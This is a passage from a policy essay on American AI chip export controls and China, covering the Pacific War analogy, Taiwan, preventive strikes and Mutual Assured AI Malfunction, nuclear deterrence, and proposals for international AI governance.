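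One objection to the theory is that the United States cut off the oil because Japan was expanding, and had been trying to conquer China since 1937. Japan could have tried to get the oil back by withdrawing. On this view, Japanese ambition caused both the embargo and the war. Those who stress economic motives reply that Japan wanted an empire largely because it feared depending on foreign suppliers. In ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart describes self-reliance as Japan's main foreign policy goal. Both sides can be partly right, since Japan's ambitions explain why Washington imposed the embargo, and its shrinking oil stocks help explain why it attacked that December instead of waiting.

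A reviewer for H-Diplo agreed with Copeland that fears about access to markets can cause conflict, but had doubts about his theory and research design. It is easier to explain a war afterward than to say in advance how pessimistic a government must become before it fights.

AI chips differ from oil in ways that make war less attractive. China can run its economy without the newest AI chips and already makes some AI chips itself, whereas a navy cannot sail without oil. Japan could also capture oilfields and pump the oil. War on the Rocks distinguishes such resources, which a conqueror can simply extract, from modern production networks. A captured chip factory would soon need foreign parts, software and engineers.

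If the theory is right, Chinese self-reliance would reduce the danger, because a country that makes its own chips has less reason to fight for someone else's. This is awkward for supporters of strict controls, who want to prevent that self-reliance. The riskiest period would be one in which China still badly needed foreign chips but no longer expected to be able to buy them.

Fear of falling behind could still matter, even without a shortage like Japan's. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview with the sanctions historian Nicholas Mulder, discusses "temporal claustrophobia", a government's sense that time is running out. It also compares the chip controls with the "ABCD circle" of American, British, Chinese and Dutch power that Japan believed was closing around it. If Chinese leaders thought AI would soon give the United States a permanent advantage, they might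 feel the same pressure even without a shortage of chips for everyday use.

### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. A war or blockade would interrupt the supply to everyone. Some people think this protects Taiwan, since China would be destroying something it needs. If the United States stops China from buying the chips, China has less to lose. A blockade would also hurt American AI companies far more than Chinese ones, which would narrow the compute gap.

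The logic is sound but incomplete, because the controls have removed only part of what China would lose. Chinese companies can still buy ordinary chips from Taiwan, and customers in China provided about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024. TSMC also makes many of the chips that Chinese AI developers rent or smuggle. Stricter enforcement would cut off that supply and weaken this restraint on China.

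Controls on chips should also have different effects from controls on the machines that make them. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, considered how to use China's dependence on imported chips as a deterrent. He discussed restricting chipmaking tools, including those for older chips, so that China would have to keep importing finished chips. Selling China chips while withholding the machines would preserve its stake in Taiwan's factories, but the present policy withholds both.

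Access to AI chips is still unlikely to decide whether China attacks Taiwan. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, long before Taiwan had a chip industry. An invasion would mean crossing a defended strait and risking war with the United States, another nuclear power. Sanctions and disrupted seaborne trade would hurt China far more than losing some AI chips. A blockade would be less risky than an invasion, but China could not be sure it would stay limited, especially as American companies would urgently need Taiwan's chips. Taiwanese politics and whether Beijing expects the United States to fight probably matter more than access to chips.

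The Taiwan argument also rests on reasoning about what China stands to lose, not on evidence of how its leaders weigh those losses. It would become more serious if those leaders believed AI was about to change the balance of power, because stopping shipments from Taiwan would then be worth much more to them.

### How the controls could keep the peace

Supporters of the controls think a wider American lead in AI would make war less likely. Governments seldom start wars they expect to lose. If China were several years behind in AI, it would have worse cyber weapons and military planning than the United States, and so less reason to expect a quick victory over Taiwan. It might take more risks if its AI were as good or better.

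The theory of the commitment problem partly supports them. An American government that expects China to overtake it has a reason to act early, and a secure lead removes that reason. But a China that expects to fall further behind may also have a reason to act early. By this reasoning, a large and steady lead is safer than one that changes quickly. Under Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the compute gap would double in 2027, so the period when the lead is growing could be more dangerous than the larger lead that follows.

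A wider lead could also give American companies time to be careful. With an 18-month lead, they could spend a year testing a dangerous model and still release it first, while a four-month lead would leave only weeks for testing. China might also race less hard if it had no chance of winning soon. But American companies are racing one another too, and a longer lead over Moonshot would not make OpenAI wait for Google. A government with a lead does not necessarily slow down either, since the United States kept building bombs throughout its nuclear monopoly.

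Selling chips also has risks. Chinese developers could use them to build better models, then use the revenue to build even better ones, and some of those models would serve China's armed forces. During the Cold War, American grinding machines probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. Washington could not take the chips back if relations got worse. Lifting the controls would not necessarily make China peaceful, either. As War on the Rocks points out, Russia's energy trade did not stop it from invading Ukraine in 2022.

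The argument for deterrence is weaker, because it requires a capability gap that the controls have not yet produced. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and smuggling have undermined the controls. With Chinese models only about four months behind, the controls have so far angered China without making it much weaker. Strict enforcement of the November rule might change this.

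### A target that can retaliate

Most countries that faced nuclear export controls could not retaliate in kind. Pakistan, for example, had nothing to withhold that would stop factories in France or the United States. Suppliers that hesitated to impose controls were mainly worried about their own sales and alliances. The Soviet Union did cut its manganese and chrome exports to the United States in the late 1940s, as the first Cold War export controls took effect, but American steelmakers found other suppliers.

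China can retaliate against American controls by threatening American industries, and it has used this leverage to bargain some of them away. Washington gave up the software ban and suspended the affiliates rule when it needed China's rare earths. Nuclear suppliers also made exceptions, as they did for India in 2008, but never because the target had threatened their industries. A control is less likely to last for decades if its target can bargain it away.

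America's allies are also exposed to Chinese retaliation. Chinese exports of gallium and germanium to the Netherlands, the home of ASML, stopped as soon as the licence requirement took effect in August 2023, although the rules did not single out any country. The risk of retaliation gives other governments a reason to stay out of future controls. Nuclear suppliers had trouble agreeing among themselves even when their customers could not punish them.

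China's ability to retaliate may also make war less likely. Japan in 1941 had no economic means of forcing the United States to sell it oil, so it had to choose between giving in and fighting. China can threaten American car factories by withholding rare earths, and in October 2025 it won a concession this way in three weeks. It would lose that option if the United States found other sources while China still depended on foreign chips. Wachtmeister expects alternatives to Chinese minerals to take time to develop, so China should keep considerable leverage in the near term.

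## Could fear of an AI monopoly lead to an attack?

A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it helpless would have a reason to attack before that happened. No government has openly attacked another's AI programme for this reason, and researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, at the high end and a team from RAND, an American research organisation, at the low end. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could cancel out nuclear weapons, and whether leaders will believe that it can.

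Most of these writers have in mind the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

### What would tempt a state to attack

The RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines how theories of preventive war would apply to AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes the study's four variables.

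The risk of an attack depends partly on how much leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power. An attack is more likely if they believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Leaders who expect slow gains that spread to everyone have little reason to attack.

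Another question is whether an attack would work. A state could choose anything from a cyberattack to an air strike, and each might stop the rival's programme, delay it or speed it up. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor apparently sped up Iraq's nuclear programme.

A government also has to weigh each method's downsides, including retaliation, against its effectiveness, because the methods with the smallest downsides may also do the least damage.

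The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Britain had no reason to attack American nuclear plants in 1946, for example, because it did not expect the United States to attack Britain. A government that expects its rival to use AGI for conquest or extortion would have a reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash applied this framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

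A state that already has AGI would know what AGI can do, and might be strong enough to attack with little harm to itself. This could explain the second finding, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. The nuclear record is mixed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, but Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, has bombed nuclear plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

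Import AI described a dilemma raised by these results. Telling policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but it also gives them the beliefs that make an attack more likely. Those beliefs are the best argument for strict chip controls. If a small American lead could soon become permanent, the controls are very valuable, and China has a stronger reason to stop the United States from using that lead.

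### What leaders seem to believe now

Neither government appears to hold these beliefs strongly. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

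This could change quickly. RAND has run exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise risk nothing by being bold, but the result fits Burdette and Demelash's account of which beliefs matter.

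### The commitment problem between nuclear powers

The inequality used earlier for the Soviet and Chinese bombs also applies to AI. State A gains by attacking a rising rival, B, if:

(p1 − a)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p2 + b)/(1 − d)

Here p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning now and later, a and b are the costs of war per period to A and B, and d is the discount factor.

Nuclear weapons affect both sides of the inequality. The risk of retaliation raises a, which makes attacking now less attractive. It also raises b, because B still has to fear A's weapons after becoming stronger. B will therefore concede more to avoid a war. Powerful AI would mainly lower p2. If it could also protect B from nuclear retaliation, it would lower b as well.

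The numbers in this table are invented. As before, d is 0.9 and p1 is 0.7. Each side loses 0.1 per period in a conventional war and a further 5 in a nuclear war, so a 6 per cent chance of nuclear war adds 0.3 to the expected loss.

| Case | Value of attacking | Most that A can get from peace | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons; B's AI will cut A's chance of winning to 0.1 | 6 | 2.8 | Attack |
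| The same, but any war has a 6 per cent chance of turning nuclear | 3 | 5.5 | Wait |
| War now carries that nuclear risk, but B's AI will soon let it win for certain at no cost | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| A sees even odds between the two nuclear cases above | 3 | 3.25 | Wait, narrowly |

With these numbers, A tolerates a much stronger rival as long as its own nuclear weapons still work, but attacks if it is more than about 56 per cent sure that AI will make them useless. Doubt about what AI can do therefore makes an attack less likely, as doubt about Soviet progress did in the 1940s.

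The result depends heavily on how bad nuclear war is. If the loss from it is 20 per period instead of 5, attacking is worth −6, and A should wait even if it is certain to lose its deterrent. A would attack only if it had a method with a much lower risk of nuclear war. At a risk of 1 per cent, attacking is worth 4 and is attractive again in the third case. This is why a nuclear power that fears another's AI is more likely to consider covert sabotage than an open strike.

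### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, as a last resort, damage the building and its equipment.

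A bid for an AI monopoly threatens other states because the country making it could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain enough power to dictate terms to the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and think no great power would wait for a rival to gain that advantage.

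"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts restraint because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A government gains nothing by racing for dominance if it knows its rivals can cripple its project and would do so rather than lose. It can still build useful AI and compete economically. Debs and Monteiro's model of nuclear programmes predicts the same restraint when rivals can see a state arming.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not they have announced it. To make it safer, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities, let rivals see more of what happens inside them, and say in advance how they would escalate.

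Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but the two threats differ in timing. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can stay safe without acting first. Under MAIM, a state may have to act first, based on its own judgement of what a rival is about to achieve. MAIM is in practice a threat of counterproliferation between great powers, whereas past attacks on nuclear plants were mostly against much weaker states.

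### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Mazarr, who also works at RAND, has several objections to MAIM, and the hardest to answer is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. China's 1964 nuclear test happened on a particular day, and inspectors could measure when Iran reached 60 per cent enrichment. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a state could keep taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

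Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds for escalation among their "wicked problems", which have no clear test of success and need constant attention. They propose that governments communicate the thresholds clearly beforehand. One possible threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. But leading companies already use AI in their research, so governments would still have to agree on how much use would cross the threshold.

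Mazarr also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely, because it has capable spies and American projects probably can't keep them out. That supports MAIM where China is watching the United States, but American agencies may find Chinese projects harder to read. In 1964 they misidentified both the design of China's bomb and the most important site. Opening data centres to rivals would help, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but it would also show an attacker what to hit. The Soviet Union and Iran both raised that objection to nuclear inspections.

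AI work is also hard to destroy because it is spread out and easy to move. Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and thinks neither country could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Researchers can move to another site, copies of a model can survive elsewhere, and much of the research on new methods needs very few chips. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that saboteurs need to stop only the most dangerous project, and that a very large training run still needs tens of thousands of chips working together.

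Even a successful attack on those chips might not gain much time. A country that lost half its AI chips and then resumed the recent pace of doubling every six months would be about six months behind. To fall four years behind, it would have to lose more than 99 per cent of them. Robert Johnson thought a four-year delay was too short to justify attacking China's bomb programme. But a few months could matter much more in AI if the leader is about to multiply the speed of its research.

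Chip controls would make an attack on China's data centres more effective because the destroyed chips would be harder to replace. China could not legally buy the best chips and would struggle to make enough of its own, whereas the United States could order more from TSMC if its own data centres were attacked. The controls therefore give China another reason to hide and protect its data centres.

Mazarr worries most about escalation. Each side would study the other's AI projects with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and might start a war over a misunderstanding. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might also be able to block their attack, which would give them a reason to attack early.

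To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states start with covert, limited sabotage and keep data centres away from people. They also think the danger exists with or without their proposal, since a state that fears for its survival will consider sabotage. In a later essay, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote of artificial superintelligence (ASI) that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". This is a fair answer to people who call MAIM immoral or provocative, but not to the charge that sabotage would fail, because a threat that can't stop the project won't deter it.

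### Can AI undo nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, who first set out the commitment problem, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that advanced AI will not end the nuclear stalemate. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

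A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. For example, if a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9 per cent reliable, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them will work. Real plans can tolerate some failures, but a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

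The defender can also use decoys and move its forces at random to make them harder to target. Greater intelligence does not help an attacker predict moves that a general chooses by tossing a coin in a closed room. Missile defence is also limited, because an enemy can build more missiles, change their paths in flight or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

Fearon's best example is North Korea. It has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He reasons that if American wealth and conventional power can't overcome a small arsenal, even explosive growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He sees conflict between nuclear powers as more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk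 of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win.

He does expect some dangers. AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and the threatened country might respond by building more weapons or putting them on higher alert. In a severe crisis, each side might then fear the other was about to strike. Cyberattacks might temporarily disable a country's command systems. If only one side had such abilities, it could also gain a large advantage in a conventional war, including one over Taiwan.

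Fearon makes a strong case against a sudden and complete escape from retaliation, which would make the third row of the table come true. His argument depends on governments having time to respond as AI improves, and he acknowledges that no one can set tight limits on what a superintelligence could do. But an attacker would need to be nearly certain that its plan would work, while the defender needs only to preserve a reasonable chance of retaliating.

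In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe about it. The editors use his chapter to qualify Fearon's, writing that a government that fears a disarming strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is a fantasy. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of what Mueller calls strategic desperation, although the war was disastrous for Japan.

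*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. But if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, the paper argues, leaders might risk nuclear war to stop it, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

Mueller is fairly optimistic overall. Wars between states are rare although hostility is common, and he sees no reason for deterrence to work less well over AI unless leaders decide that AI has made the world much more dangerous. He adds that China might prefer to let American companies lead, then copy their work and try to use it better. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

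He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. Washington will find this advice hard to follow, because companies talk up AGI to attract investment and their claims get much more attention than the government's.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on AI projects. A state can make the attack likely to fail, make it too damaging to the attacker, or make peace more attractive.

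Protection includes guarding, hiding and hardening facilities, and keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Much of this threatens nobody, but the state has to pay for it in advance, it may slow research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. The size and variety of the American AI industry already provide some protection. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whichever country develops it first, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

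Threats of retaliation cost less, and both countries already have the forces to make a large attack very dangerous. These threats are less useful against a small or secret attack. Few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run, and the victim might not know who was responsible. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not deter an attack, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept equal damage to both sides.

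The leading country could try to remove its rivals' reason for attacking by reassuring them. It could offer shared research, be open about its AI projects, or promise not to use AI to threaten a rival's survival. Patell and Guest explain that such promises are difficult because a country that would suffer for breaking a pledge today may think it has little to lose by breaking it once AI has made the country far more powerful. A new president also may not share the intentions of the president who made the pledge.

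They also think a little reassurance may be enough, because China would have to believe three things before it felt threatened enough to attack: that AI can give one country decisive power, that the United States will get that power, and that it would use it to destroy China's independence. If Chinese leaders put even odds on each of these, given the ones before it, they would see only a one in eight chance that all three are true. If a partly believable promise halved the last probability, that chance would fall to one in 16. This might be enough to prevent an attack even if China still did not trust the United States.

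Some of these measures conflict. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, so it requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, while protection is meant to make them hard to damage. If a country protects its data centres so well that no one can stop its research, its rivals may think it is preparing to seek dominance. Mueller treats deliberate vulnerability as one possible form of reassurance, but doubts that it would be easy to arrange for an industry as large and as private as the American one. Better methods for tracing cyberattacks avoid this problem because they make retaliation more believable without making anyone else less safe.

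### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

In late August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) brought the idea of attacking Chinese data centres to a wider public. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He examines what the United States and China might do before and after one of them gets AGI, but does not predict when AGI will arrive.

His recommendation is more cautious than the headlines about it. He advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might "intervene to stop China from developing AGI". He also wants the government to open diplomatic channels on AI with China, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

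The exercise would examine military strikes among other options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's claim that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also wrote that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions", but warned that bombing them would cross a major threshold in relations with China.

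At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, replied that striking data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

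Chinese commentators took the proposal as a sign of American hostility. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, told Kankan News that such talk showed the United States was getting anxious. Chinese Press, a Chinese-language site in Canada, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said discussing strikes so openly would by itself poison the atmosphere.

The United States considered a similar attack on China's nuclear weapons program in 1963 and 1964, and careful study helped persuade President Johnson against it. Stokes's exercise could have the same effect, since officials would have to say which sites mattered, how long a strike would delay China and how China would respond. But Johnson's advisers worked in secret. A public debate about bombing data centres gives Beijing a reason to protect its own and to plan similar attacks, even if American officials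 conclude that strikes would be a mistake.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran has already attacked American-owned data centres, though for reasons other than fear of an AI monopoly. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

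The attacks show that data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and that a government at war may treat a commercial one as a military target, even in a country that is not its main enemy. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that physical sabotage is possible, at least against buildings without strong defences.

Iran's strikes, which damaged three data centres in the Gulf, provide little evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI. Iran was already under attack, so it did not have to decide whether hitting a data centre was worth the risk of ending a peace. It gave no sign of fearing an American AI monopoly, and the damage could hardly have slowed AI research in the United States.

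Most attacks on nuclear programmes also took place during wars already under way, so data centres may be in most danger in a war that starts over something else. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces. Fear of starting a war would no longer restrain them, although both would still have to fear nuclear escalation.

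## What would make AI controls acceptable to the states they exclude?

States without the bomb accepted the NPT largely because their neighbours did too and they could still have nuclear energy. American chip controls offer China nothing similar. They restrict what it can buy or rent but put no limit on American AI. A bargain China could accept would have to give it useful AI, some protection against other countries' AI, or both.

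### When the benefit is also the danger

A country can generate electricity with fuel enriched elsewhere without getting much closer to a bomb, provided that inspectors watch the spent fuel. With AI, the useful capability often can't be separated from the dangerous one. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far deadlier. Similarly, an AI system that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as the people who repair the flaws.

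This makes it hard to settle on a share of the leader's AI that suits both sides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an excluded state could gain 8 by defying the controls and building its own AI, and that the leader gains 5 if the state complies. The leader offers the share in return for compliance.

| Kind of access | Value of full access to the excluded state | Cost of full access to the leader's security | Share the state needs | Most the leader will grant |
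|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy of the model | 20 | 25 | 40% | 20% |
| Supervised use | 20 | 10 | 40% | 50% |
| Supervised use, with a fear of being cut off | 12 | 10 | 67% | 50% |

Only the second row allows a deal. Supervision lowers the leader's risk, but a leader that can cut off someone making poison can also cut off a whole country during a dispute. If the excluded state expects to be cut off, the deal fails again. Nuclear fuel raised the same fear. Brazil ordered its West German enrichment plant in 1975, a year after the United States had cast doubt on whether it would supply the fuel it had promised for Brazilian reactors.

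### What the excluded states ask for

China wants freedom to develop AI itself. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries catch up and coordinate national rules. They did not propose giving it inspectors or the power to stop a dangerous project.

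An organisation of this kind would help China sell its AI abroad, and equal rights are worth most to a country that already has the engineers and factories to use them. But it also appeals to poorer countries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping them build AI capacity. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data were scarcest.

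Countries that buy American chips mostly complain about unreliable supply and rules they had no part in making. When President Biden's Diffusion Rule put quotas on most members of the European Union, the European Commission said Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Singapore's ministers told parliament in early 2025 that the country enforces multilateral export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. They added that they would not tolerate companies using Singapore to evade those controls. Malaysia went further that July by requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. It did so under American pressure, so its cooperation is weak evidence that it considers the controls legitimate.

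The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could lose customers. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one. Two years later the prime minister, Dick Schoof, called ASML's economic interests extremely important. Japan's industry minister said in 2023 that its controls on chipmaking machines were not aimed at any particular country. When Washington withdrew waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories in 2025, South Korea replied that their stable operation mattered to the world's chip supply.

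Reliable access and a vote on the rules might satisfy Singapore or the Netherlands, but would not satisfy China, which objects to being kept behind at all.

### Four designs

| Design | What it offers the excluded | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead shared with partners | Chips or AI services, on conditions | The leading state and its allies | China gets nothing and builds its own; partners resell |
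| Nonproliferation with rules of use | Civilian AI, and restraint by rivals | The recognised AI powers together | Models are easy to copy; the powers ignore their own rules |
| An international monopoly | A share in the control and profits of a single project | An international body | States refuse to give up their own projects, or one captures the body |
| A cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable | Military AI or protection, for outsiders that follow its standards | Leading states and companies | A member hides military AI among civilian systems |

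The first design already exists in part. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing. The Emirates promised to guard against diversion and to finance data centres of at least equal size in the United States. So a rich buyer will accept strict conditions to get good chips. But the arrangement does nothing for China, and it leaves everyone else dependent on the leader's good behaviour. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a single state might well end up dominant, and see no reason to expect it to be as restrained as the United States was during its nuclear monopoly.

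They call the second design "NPT+" and consider it the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technology with a strong precedent. A few recognised powers would keep advanced AI, accept rules on its use and stop it from spreading. China could accept this if it were one of those powers. The NPT recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state in 1968, though China did not join until 1992. India, Brazil and others would then be excluded, and India has already refused to join the NPT, which recognises China's nuclear weapons but not its own. AI would also be harder to contain than uranium, since millions of ordinary people use it.

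An international monopoly would revive the idea behind the Baruch Plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it needs less intrusive monitoring than limits on many national projects. If only one body may train the most advanced models, any large training run outside it breaks the rules, so inspectors do not have to decide whether a country's run is harmless. But governments would have to give up control of a technology they expect to decide their wealth and security. Stalin would not do that with nuclear technology in 1946, and the US government shows no interest in doing it with AI now. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

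### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would give up on controlling AI itself. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors could check compliance only by seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. They therefore reject an "IAEA for AI". They also doubt that any one state can enforce controls alone, citing DeepSeek's progress despite the American chip rules. They think a US-Chinese partnership on the Soviet-American model would be too narrow, because other governments and private companies matter too much to leave out.

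Their alternative is a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep AI weapons easy to tell from civilian systems. Members might put a cryptographic mark in every military AI system, run it on special chips, or develop it on networks cut off from civilian ones. They might also require military AI to record its reasoning in a form auditors can follow. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to get military AI or protection from members, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes its customers accept safeguards.

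Rockets show how such a distinction can arise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept using above-ground liquid-fuelled rockets, which could carry more. This made missiles and space launchers easy to tell apart, though nobody did it for arms control.

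Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join the cartel for commercial reasons. Timber with a sustainability certificate sells for more, and some large retailers will not stock any other timber. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. Governments can also provide services that companies cannot, such as the customs checks that keep conflict diamonds out of trade. Armed forces are large customers for AI, so they could require their suppliers to meet the cartel's standards.

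A serious weakness of the proposal is that a missing mark does not prove a system is civilian, because marking depends on the owner's honesty. A general model that plans deliveries for a supermarket could also plan them for an army, with no mark and no special chip. Vaynman and Volpe leave the exact rules to later research. They accept that the cartel works only if cheating brings a small advantage that does not stay secret for long, and if the rules do not expose companies' sensitive information. If AI began to multiply the speed of AI research, a few months of hidden cheating could bring a large advantage, and the first condition would fail.

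The United States could join such a cartel with China and still deny China chips. The United States and the Soviet Union enforced the NPT together while CoCom was withholding Western technology from the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when it agreed to help stop other states from getting them. China might be less willing to police Brazil's AI while the United States was still trying to slow China's.

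### Sharing AI without handing it over

Supervised access is the most practical way to share the benefits. Customers would send questions to a model in someone else's data centre and get answers back, without holding the model themselves. The operator could refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who kept making them. Much commercial AI already works this way. However, customers might still use the answers to train a model of their own, which is called distillation. The operator may also be able to see what customers ask, which a foreign hospital might accept but a foreign defence ministry would not.

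An operator that answered to several governments might reduce excluded states' fear of being cut off. The IAEA has tried something similar with nuclear fuel, keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A member in good standing can buy from it if its usual supply fails for political reasons. An AI reserve would need its chips replaced regularly and a host that could not simply seize it.

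Sharing AI revenue could compensate poorer countries for leaving the most advanced AI to others, without spreading dangerous capabilities such as the ability to break into networks. Money would be a poor substitute for advanced AI in China's case, because China wants security as well as income. So far, Washington has instead sought money for itself, by negotiating shares of Nvidia's revenue from chips sold to China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the H200s it could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The low orders suggest that permission to buy older chips at a premium is a weak inducement.

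The timing of any benefit matters. Karl Mueller advises making rewards continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that neither side can take its gains and leave. North Korea's 1994 deal did badly on this point because the United States kept delaying what it had promised.

### Limits on the leader

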